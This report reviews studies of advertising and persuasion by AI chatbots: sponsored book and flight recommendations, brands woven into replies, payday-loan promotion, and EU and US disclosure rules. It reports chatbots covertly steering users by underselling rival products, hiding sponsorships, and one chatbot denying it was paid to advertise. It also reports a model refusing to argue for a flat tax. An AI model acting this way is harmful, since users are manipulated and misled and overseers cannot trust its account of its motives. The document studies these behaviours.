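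Even an investor who kept the bank in mind would have found it hard to correct for its influence. She could lower an adviser's estimate of the value of a coin jar by a few dollars, but with two funds she can only take the advice or reject it. Always doing the opposite would be no wiser than always following the advice, because the chatbot promoted the better fund about half the time. If she ignored the advice and chose as unadvised investors did, her chance of picking the better fund would rise by about 28 percentage points when the advice was bad and fall by about 26 when it was good. To do better, she would have to compare the fees herself, and the disclosure did not help her with the arithmetic.

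## Shopping chatbots that favour sponsored products

The index-fund experiment used a fictional bank, but real chatbots now earn money from advertisers. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service was available in 89 countries.

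### Beside the answer or inside it

ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to people on its free version or low-cost Go plan, but its more expensive plans have no ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how Google places ads above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Anthropic has ruled out sponsored links next to its chatbot Claude's answers and unsolicited product placements inside them.

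OpenAI has since introduced an ad format with pictures, shown while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, OpenAI, 2026). Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes it as advertising in the processing time between prompts.

Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to work out from several messages what a user wants, then runs an auction for the ad space. The conversation therefore affects which ad appears. OpenAI promises in its advertising principles that ads do not affect answers, and that they are kept separate from answers and clearly labelled.

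Suppose Ana asks a chatbot which mattress would suit her back. If it compares three and a labelled box underneath advertises a fourth, she knows how to interpret the box because she has seen thousands like it. If the chatbot has a hidden preference, it might recommend the fourth mattress in its own words and explain why it suits her, with nothing separating that recommendation from the rest of the answer. Google's ads within AI Overviews fall between these cases. They appear inside the summary, but they come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns, so the model has not turned them into its own advice.

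It is much harder to check whether a payment has changed a chatbot's answer than whether an advertisement has a label, because the chatbot might have recommended the same product anyway. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives and logs. An outsider could ask the same questions many times on a plan with ads and on one without, then look for brands that come up more often on the plan with ads. But the two plans might use different models, and the test would miss a preference built into both.

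Advertising can also enter a chatbot's answer through outside software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures advertising by MCP servers, programs that connect AI agents to tools and data such as a shop's catalogue. A company that keeps advertisers away from its model could still pass on a slanted list of products from one of these servers.

### One book in five

Salvi and colleagues tested what a hidden preference can do to people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-liked titles, to receive after the study. One book in five was "sponsored", but no publisher had paid for anything. A computer chose the sponsored books at random from those that matched each request. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different ways of shopping within each of two studies:

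- Some used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- Others asked a chatbot, which showed five books at a time with the sponsored one first. All five had their normal catalogue descriptions.
- In a persuasion group, the chatbot wrote its own description of each book. It had instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored one and never to reveal this.
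- A labelled group met an equally pushy chatbot, but read a warning that it would promote some books and saw "Sponsored" next to each of them.
- In a concealment group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade subtly, avoid suspicion and keep its descriptions similar in length.

The chatbots ran on five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results did not differ reliably between them. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books the system seemed to favour.

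| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of the books they marked that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
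| Chatbot that conceals its persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no reliable difference when the chatbot only put the sponsored book first. Sponsored choices rose substantially when the chatbot wrote its own, slanted descriptions. People's choices therefore depended much more on what the chatbot wrote than on whether they used a chatbot or a search page.

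### What the detection score measures

Detection accuracy combines participants' answers to two questions. Participants who reported no bias scored zero. The others scored the share of the books they marked that were actually sponsored, so someone who marked three books, two of them sponsored, scored 67%. A group's score is the average across all its participants, which equals the share who reported bias multiplied by the average score among those who did. In the persuasion group, that is 0.223 × 0.801, or about 17.9%.

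The score was only 17.9% because most people reported nothing, not because they were suspicious but guessed badly. The few who did notice something were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured.

Even the 22.3% probably includes some false alarms. In the search group, 11.7% reported bias, but the books they marked were sponsored only slightly more often than chance would predict, so many of them were probably guessing. Active persuasion raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 39 percentage points but the share who reported bias by only about 11.

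At least 39% of the persuasion group chose a sponsored book without reporting any bias, even assuming that everyone who did report bias also chose one. That is about twice the share who would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Many people therefore followed the chatbot without noticing that it was steering them, or at least without being willing to say so.

The labelled group's results are harder to interpret. Everyone in it was shown a warning and labels, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Some may have overlooked both. Others may have seen them but answered "no" because they did not consider openly labelled promotion to be bias. The survey had no question about whether they had noticed any sponsorship, so the score reflects both whether people recognised the sponsored books and whether they thought the chatbot was fair. High accuracy is also less impressive in this group because the labels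 showed people which books were sponsored.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. A shopper would know that somebody had paid to promote the book but still read the description as ordinary advice. This fits the path model of sponsored content, in which recognising an advertisement barely changed attitudes unless people also understood its purpose.

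### Selling by leaving things out

Salvi and colleagues also checked every book description for eleven persuasion techniques. They used three language models and counted a technique only when all three found it. The persuasion group's chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book and hardly any others. They were also much more likely to link the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. False claims were rare.

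The chatbots added caveats or discouraging remarks, which the researchers call *active hedging*, 55 percentage points more often for non-sponsored books than for sponsored ones. They also gave non-sponsored books flat descriptions 42 percentage points more often. A flat description might name the genre but give no reason to read the book. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

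Hedging about rival books and describing them flatly predicted people's choices best. People were about 21 points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about every rival but never about the sponsored book than when it hedged equally about all the books. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for linking a book to the reader's tastes.

Praise had no reliable association with choice, but it may still have had an effect. The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, so there were hardly any unpraised ones to compare them with.

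The researchers also did not assign the techniques at random. A chatbot might hedge more when the other four books really are a poor match, so the reader might have picked the sponsored one anyway. When the analysis also included features such as the length and confidence of the descriptions, the associations shrank and fell just short of statistical significance. There is good evidence that chatbots undersold rival books, but weaker evidence that this changed people's minds.

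Underselling would also explain why so few people noticed. Most of what shoppers know about selling is how sellers promote their own goods, with praise, discounts and deadlines. A remark that a novel "starts slowly" doesn't fit that pattern, and it sounds candid because a shop assistant who wants a sale is unlikely to criticise the stock. The remark may even make the chatbot seem more honest, and people examine arguments less closely when they think the speaker is honest.

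A flat description is even harder to notice, because it contains nothing to object to. A reader would have to compare all five descriptions and ask why four of them are dull. Even then, she might conclude that the books themselves are dull. Only someone who already knew the books, and so had little need for advice, could tell that the chatbot had left out their best features.

Results from the concealment group support this explanation. Its chatbots sounded more even-handed and gave far fewer flat descriptions, but they still hedged about rival books 38 percentage points more often than about sponsored ones. Participants in this group reported bias about as rarely as people using the search page, yet they chose sponsored books nearly twice as often. Concealment did make the chatbot somewhat less influential, as 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when it didn't have to hide its persuasion.

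### What the experiment says about labels

The labelled group chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than the persuasion group. Salvi and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, but the result does not rule out a benefit from labels. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the study's many comparisons, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Persuasion had raised sponsored choices by 38.8 points over the search page, so the labels and warning could have removed about two-fifths of that increase, or none of it. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

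Participants were also not randomly assigned between the persuasion and labelled groups, a problem that more participants would not have solved. The persuasion group took part between 19 and 26 January 2026 and the labelled group between 9 and 11 February. The people recruited in February may have differed from those recruited in January, and OpenAI's February launch of advertising in ChatGPT may have made some of them warier of chatbots. The concealment and labelled groups ran at the same time, so the difference between them is more trustworthy, but it does not show the effect of labels alone because the chatbots also wrote differently.

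The labelled group received both a general warning and a mark on each sponsored book, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The chatbot could also discuss the label, and in some conversations it presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant, much as readers of sponsored blogs took payment as a sign of expertise.

The result still suggests that labels will not be enough. More than half of the people who had a warning and a label chose a sponsored book, far above the 20% expected by chance.

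### Whether the readers lost anything

Following the chatbot's recommendation could be reasonable. Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others and matched people's requests just as well. Someone who saw the label but chose the book anyway because it seemed to suit their taste was coping sensibly. In the index-fund experiment, by contrast, people the chatbot steered to the worse fund lost money.

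Salvi and colleagues measured how much people valued their choice by offering them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between the groups. The researchers take this as evidence of genuine conviction, since people who had given in to pressure should have been more likely to take the money. But books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar. Most of them evidently cared little which book they picked, so they had little reason to resist. They might examine a chatbot's advice more carefully if they were spending their own money on something expensive, such as a washing machine.

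The researchers then told participants about the sponsorship and let them choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by only 1 point in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance. In the persuasion group, 26 of 404 people switched from the book to the dollar, and 5 switched the other way. Friestad and Wright's change-of-meaning principle predicts this shift away from the book, though most people who had kept the book at first chose it again.

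The fall was as large in the labelled group as in the other two, although its members could already have known from the labels which books were sponsored. Perhaps they learned what the chatbot had been trying to do only from the explanation, which is closer to an intent disclosure. Participants may also have taken the explanation as a hint that they ought to feel manipulated. The share fell by 3 points even where the chatbot had used neutral descriptions, so some people seem to have reacted to the sponsorship alone.

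### Advertisements in a cover letter

Salvi and colleagues' participants knew they were shopping, so a sales motive should have been fairly easy to think of. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied people using a chatbot for other things. Their 179 participants believed the study was about the chatbot's personality, and spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals, writing a story and drafting a cover letter.

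For about two-thirds of the participants, the chatbot worked advertisements into its replies. It identified the topic of the conversation, guessed the user's interests and personality, and mentioned a suitable brand wherever it could. For example, it might mention a travel website to someone planning a trip. The average conversation contained nearly eight brand mentions. Half of the people who received advertisements also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained one.

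Between 67% and 88% of the people in each advertising group noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements, and therefore a persuasion tactic. One participant assumed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook product links for references. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the better of the two models in the study, people who received unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and helpful than people who received none did.

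GPT-3.5, the weaker model, promoted products less smoothly. One participant called it "more of a salesperson", and people formed worse opinions of the products it mentioned. A model that writes well can fit a brand into useful advice, but when the writing is poor, the brand stands out and readers recognise the advertising. GPT-4o's advertisements were sometimes out of place too, and participants often complained about those in cover letters. One participant, apparently a teacher, found that the chatbot had added praise for the design website Canva to an account of her hobbies.

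Only about half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link noticed it. Hardly any clicked on it (three or four according to the paper, two according to Tang and colleagues' presentation *Ads That Talk Back*). About 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One asked if it was a "spokesbot" for a company it kept mentioning. Another asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and the chatbot said no.

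Asking about a speaker's motive is a natural response to a suspicious remark in conversation, and an honest friend would have answered truthfully. Here the shopper had to rely on the chatbot she doubted to tell her its motive. A chatbot that denies being paid may remove a correct suspicion, so a truthful answer when people ask about payment could protect them better than a link they don't click.

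The study is small, with about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising, and it involved many comparisons. It measured opinions, not purchases. Most of the participants' criticism of the advertising came after the questionnaire had raised the subject, which may have prompted some of it. Still, the main finding was that people often noticed what the chatbot was recommending without recognising the commercial motive, which agrees with the book experiment.

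### What models do with a hint

The book-selling chatbots were told to persuade, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how models behave when a company only encourages them to favour its sponsors. The study made 23 models assistants on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions left the models free to decide what to recommend. All the customers were simulated, so the tests show how the models behave but not how people respond.

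In the first test, a customer asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In the second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. All the models sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The table gives results for five models, averaged over the versions of each test.

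| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight (first test) | Did not disclose the sponsorship when it raised a sponsored flight (second test) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

A model that put customers first in one test did not always do so in the other. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of these five models, but when it mentioned one, it almost never revealed the sponsorship. Its customers would have seen fewer slanted recommendations but had less chance of recognising them. Grok was more open about sponsorship but described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95% of the time.

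Omission was the main problem here too. When the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, and the price in 21%. They did not invent facts about prices or journey times, so a customer who checked every statement would have found nothing false.

Models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poor (49%). This is partly reasonable, because the extra cost hurts a rich customer less, but paying double for a similar flight still doesn't help her.

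In a third test, a customer in financial trouble asked each model for advice. The model's instructions encouraged it to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, if this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did, so the others' behaviour was not an unavoidable result of following instructions.

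Travel agents have always earned commission, so a customer might expect a booking site's assistant to work for the site and favour its partners. That could justify mentioning a sponsored flight, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out the sponsorship. It also doesn't explain what happened when the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interest. Many recommended the sponsored flight less often, as they should have, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more in almost every version of the test, often over 90% of the time. A company that gives this instruction would still have to test how its chatbot responds.

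Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of which Wu and colleagues had not used. These ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, but almost never when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. The replication also showed how easily a mistake can distort measurements of concealment, which rely on another model to classify whether each reply discloses the sponsorship. When Maier and colleagues accidentally gave that model the chatbot's private reasoning as well, it counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

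These percentages describe early 2026, and AI companies have since released newer models. The tests also made price the only important difference between flights, while real travellers care about departure times and legroom. Still, the results suggest that an answer can be slanted without a determined manipulator. A mild line in a company's instructions was often enough, and someone could write such a line without thinking about persuasion.

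### What US law covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US rule, the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. The Act is older than chatbots, but Wu and colleagues argue that several of the FTC's existing positions apply to them. The closest concerns rankings that look objective but depend on payment. In 2020 the FTC brought a complaint over such rankings against the company behind LendEDU, a loan comparison website. A chatbot that recommends a flight because of a commission, but presents this as neutral advice, would be doing much the same thing.

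The FTC has also objected to hidden fees, unfair price comparisons, and prompts that repeat until people give in. Wu and colleagues add that a chatbot should not withhold such details until a customer has chosen a product, even if it then tells her to check them. They say a company could break the law by using the models that left out sponsorships or prices as shopping chatbots. They present this only as a possibility because their tests involved no real customers.

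These rules most directly address customers not knowing that somebody paid, and a "Sponsored" label deals with that problem. The label doesn't change the rest of the answer. A chatbot can call a rival book slow and describe three others in a single dull line without saying anything false or leaving out a fee or price. To prove deception, a regulator would probably need to compare many answers and show that the dull lines went to the books nobody had paid to promote.

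## A political chatbot: disclosing that it is an AI or disclosing what it wants

Political campaigns can use chatbots to argue for their policies. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. A voter who reads this identity disclosure still doesn't know who wants to change her mind, or in which direction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether an identity disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive, and whether an intent disclosure has a larger effect.

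### A persuader that relies on facts

Their experiment reuses the design of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their support for that position before and after the conversation.

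The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies at random, including telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. A month after people had talked to the model GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

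The fact-based strategy also made the models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this strategy, compared with 78% under the others. But the errors don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

Persuasion of this kind may be hard to recognise, because a series of relevant statistics looks like what a helpful assistant would provide.

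### One chatbot, three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026. Each person rated one of 60 policy positions, talked with a chatbot that supported it, and then rated it again. The researchers chose positions where the earlier study had found fairly large effects, so that a disclosure would have some influence to reduce.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its fact-based instructions came from the 2025 study and also told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. In half of the pilot runs, it refused to argue for a flat tax that would cost poorer people more, so the researchers softened the wording. They presented every conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy".

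The chatbot had no information about who had seen which disclosure, so only the survey pages differed:

- The control group saw no disclosure.
- The label group saw a card before the chat with the EU's badge for AI-generated content. It stated that the conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this during the chat.
- The intent group saw the same card with more information. It gave the position the chatbot would argue for, and explained that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion by presenting facts and expert views, and to conceal this aim. It also quoted the instructions. The banner repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

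Both cards stayed on screen for at least ten seconds.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot in at least one message | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived (1–7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

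The label made almost no difference, while the intent disclosure halved the shift in opinion. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the intent group moved 6.8 points less than the label group (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). They also estimate that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues. Their method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the average, which makes such a consistent result more likely, but the reduction also appeared separately in the more and less persuadable halves of the list.

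### Showing that a label does almost nothing

The researchers used an *equivalence test* to check whether the data ruled out any effect of the label large enough to matter. An ordinary statistical test can't establish that the label was ineffective, because it can miss a real effect when a study has too few people. Before collecting data, the researchers set the smallest effect that would matter at 3.7 points in either direction, about 0.15 standard deviations.

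For this test, the researchers calculate two probabilities. The first is the chance of a result at least as low as the observed one if the label had increased persuasion by 3.7 points. The second is the chance of a result at least as high as the observed one if the label had reduced persuasion by 3.7 points. If both probabilities are below 5%, the researchers conclude that the true effect lies between those limits.

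The label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 1.23. The estimate is smaller than the raw gap of 0.5 because it adjusts for people's starting opinions. It is (3.7 − 0.06) ÷ 1.23, or about 3.0, standard errors below the upper limit. If the true effect were 3.7 points, an estimate this low or lower would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The lower limit is slightly further away, so the label passes both parts of the test.

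The 90% confidence interval (−1.97 to 2.08) leads to the same conclusion because it lies entirely within the limits. The label could still have reduced persuasion by almost 2 points, about a sixth of the chatbot's effect. That difference might matter to a campaign that reached millions of voters, but it would be a small effect for a rule meant to help people judge what they are told.

### Why the label failed

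The simplest explanation is that the label gave people no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. In the control group, which saw no AI label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. In the label group, 97.8% recalled the label, so few people had overlooked it.

But people don't always know that a message comes from an AI, and labels have had little effect in those cases too. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message came with a label naming an expert AI model, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it, and 39% thought a person had. Support for the policies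 rose by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in conversation. Its 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, and a chatbot argued against it. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others had been told the chatbot was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, with no reliable difference between the two groups. In the expert group, 45% wrote comments that clearly assumed a human partner, while 21% suspected an AI.

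Learning that the source was an AI apparently gave people in these studies no reason to doubt what it wrote. Whether a statistic about student athletes is true doesn't depend on who presents it. The AI label also doesn't reveal a motive, and it may even reassure people who think of machines as neutral.

The evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect on their opinions.

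*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious exception. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Compared with a neutral control conversation, confidence in the theory fell by 13.8 points among people who believed they were talking to a person and by 7.9 points among those who knew it was an AI. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the disclosed AI, which is the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

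Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on health. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This may have left a more trusting group, although the excluded people had started with similar beliefs. If the result holds, disclosing that a chatbot is an AI can matter when people would otherwise believe they were talking to a human and the topic affects them personally. An AI that telephones voters in a natural voice might meet both conditions. The chatbot in the British experiment did not meet the first, because almost everybody recognised it as an AI.

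### What changed when people knew the aim

The intent group scored 0.71 points higher than the label group on a 7-point scale of persuasion knowledge, on which participants reported whether they had noticed the chatbot trying to influence them and could identify its strategies. The intent group also reported 0.49 points more counterarguing and found the chatbot more manipulative and less likeable.

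Anger rose by only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance, and averaged below 2 out of 7 in every group. This suggests that people resisted mainly by thinking of objections, not because they resented the attempt. That fits the forewarning research, in which people used a warning to prepare counterarguments.

The intent group also found the campaign's methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points) and favoured stronger penalties for organisations that use them (by 0.35 points). The AI label affected neither opinion. Participants could evidently hold an organisation responsible for what the software did, at least when the questionnaire reminded them that a campaign was behind the chat.

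Without any disclosure, the control group scored about 4.6 out of 7 for persuasion knowledge, somewhat above the midpoint. Many of its members therefore seem to have noticed the persuasion attempt, yet the group still moved 12.6 points. Others may have realized it only when they answered the questionnaire. The chatbot's success can't all have come from people failing to notice that it was trying to persuade them.

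### Whether persuasion knowledge caused the reduction

Because the disclosure was randomly assigned, we can conclude that it reduced persuasion, but not how. One explanation, based on Friestad and Wright's model, is that the disclosure helped people understand the chatbot's aim, so they examined its arguments more critically and changed their views less. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

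The persuasion knowledge scale was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered a prediction about it in advance. Its questions closely resembled the disclosure. People who had just read that a chatbot had instructions to change their opinion should be more likely to agree that it was trying to influence them, whether or not the disclosure affected how they read its arguments, so a rise of 0.71 points is, if anything, surprisingly small.

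Another problem is that participants answered the questions about persuasion knowledge, counterarguing and anger after giving their final opinion of the policy. Someone who noticed that her opinion had barely changed might conclude that she must have been arguing back.

The chat transcripts partly solve this, because people wrote their messages before giving their final opinion. People in the intent group were about twice as likely to disagree openly as people in the other groups. They also wrote slightly more messages, 3.4 on average against 3.0, but that difference is too small to explain the doubling. Most people in every group never openly disagreed, so the transcripts can't show how much silent counterarguing contributed.

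The disclosure also combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim. That instruction may explain much of the disclosure's effect. A person can accept that a campaign wants her support but distrust a chatbot instructed to hide this. She would suspect what the discussion of the lawyer's speech called a reporting bias. The experiment can't separate reactions to the three parts, because nobody saw only part of the disclosure.

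All participants knew the outreach came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the control group had a clue about the chatbot's motive and which side it was on. The experiment therefore measures how much a blunt statement adds to that clue. A disclosure might have a larger effect on people who think they are using a neutral assistant, since they would have more to learn from it.

Some of the reduction may have come from participants trying not to look gullible. They answered the same three questions before and after the chat, and those who knew the chatbot was meant to change their answers may have kept them steady even if their opinions had changed.

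### The half that remained

People in the intent group still moved 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position. Some may have forgotten the intent disclosure, since only 79.1% recalled it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who recalled it, assuming it had no effect on anyone else. If these people would otherwise have moved about 13 points, they still moved more than 4.

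People should sometimes change their minds when they learn relevant facts, even if the source wants them to, so being partly persuaded may have been reasonable. The researchers used language models to check 12,681 of the chatbot's claims and classified 95.7% as accurate. GPT-4o was much less accurate with the same instructions in 2025, so newer models may not have to sacrifice accuracy to persuade.

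But the chatbot had instructions to support one side, and like the book-selling chatbots, it could mislead by omission. The experiment did not test the effect of a fair presentation of both sides, so nobody can say whether a shift of 12 points, 6 points or none was warranted.

It also measured opinions only once after the chat. In the flattery experiments, people's scepticism seemed to fade before their pleasure did. If the same happens here, the disclosure could protect people on the day of the chat but less by the time of an election a month later.

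### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. Companies that break the article's rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

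The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the notice should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust. Yet the notice has to reveal only the system's "artificial, non-human nature". The experiment suggests that revealing this is not enough to make people more critical of a chatbot they already recognise as one.

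Providers don't have to give notice when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. Almost everybody in the control group recognised that the chatbot was an AI, but this may not be enough. The Commission limits the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt", and excludes systems open to people who may be more easily misled, such as children. The rule therefore has some value even if most adults don't need the notice.

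Under the guidelines, AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or handling correspondence, should also disclose whom they are acting for. An agent that wrote to voters for a political party would then have to name the party, but it would not have to reveal what it was trying to make them believe. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

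The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) instead requires each political advertisement to carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor. Where relevant, the label must also name the election or proposed law it concerns and state whether the advertiser targeted particular people. A longer notice must state how much was spent and where the money came from. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

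Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see this as a better template for persuasive chatbots. They write that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but its definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means", so it might include a chatbot that a party runs to win votes. The definition does not cover people expressing their own political views.

The experiment supports the regulation's approach only indirectly, because the disclosure it tested did not name a sponsor, describe targeting or mention money. A voter can often infer the aim from the words "political advertisement" and a party's name, but she has to make that inference herself. A sponsor's name could also make her trust the chatbot more. If a nurses' union paid for a chatbot about hospital funding, some voters would take the sponsorship as a sign of expertise, as readers did with sponsored bloggers.

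### The case for disclosing intent

Disclosing a chatbot's intent gives people information they need and can't easily get themselves. Someone who knows that a chatbot argues for one side can ask it for the opposing case or check what it left out. Most people would want to know if a conversation partner had instructions to change their political opinions, even if they decided to listen anyway. Participants who were told this in the experiment didn't become much angrier or end the conversation sooner.

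But disclosure depends on the honesty of the organisation that writes it. A campaign could describe its chatbot as a neutral information service, which might be worse than no disclosure. The political advertising rules have the same problem. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU guidelines on political-ads regulation* reports that the Commission describes the rules as a system of truthful self-declaration. Sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of what they declare, but a foreign influence operation is unlikely to declare itself.

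Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare a chatbot's written instructions with the disclosure, but this would miss any persuasive aim built in by other means. Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating at least a dozen replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would change the person's mind most. This selection step would not appear in the chatbot's instructions, so an auditor would also have to examine how the company built the system and test what it does.

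Disclosures may also lose their effect as people get used to them. Participants had agreed to be in a study, saw only one card and could not skip it for ten seconds, yet about a fifth did not recall the part about intent. The Commission warns in its guidelines of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere. If every AI shop assistant, tutor and game character had to announce an aim, people might stop reading the notices before they ever used a political chatbot. Requiring the disclosure only where an organisation wants to change opinions or sell something would help, but regulators would then have to decide which chatbots qualify.

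### What it costs a sound message

The disclosure halved the influence of a chatbot whose claims were mostly true. The same could happen to a health agency's chatbot that answers doubts about vaccines. *Just the Facts* (2026) finds that conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs mainly by supplying relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. Participants in the original experiments on these conversations were told they would talk to a neutral AI system. If they had read that it was trying to talk them out of their belief, that belief might have weakened less.

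*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that treatments that made a chatbot less persuasive also lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally and made them less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions. They could therefore lose a useful check on their mistakes.

A drop in persuasion may or may not be a loss, depending on whether the disclosure makes people scrutinize the chatbot's claims more closely or only discount everything it writes. If it increases scrutiny, it would do little harm to a health agency with strong evidence. The extra counterarguing suggests some scrutiny, but people can counterargue sound claims too.

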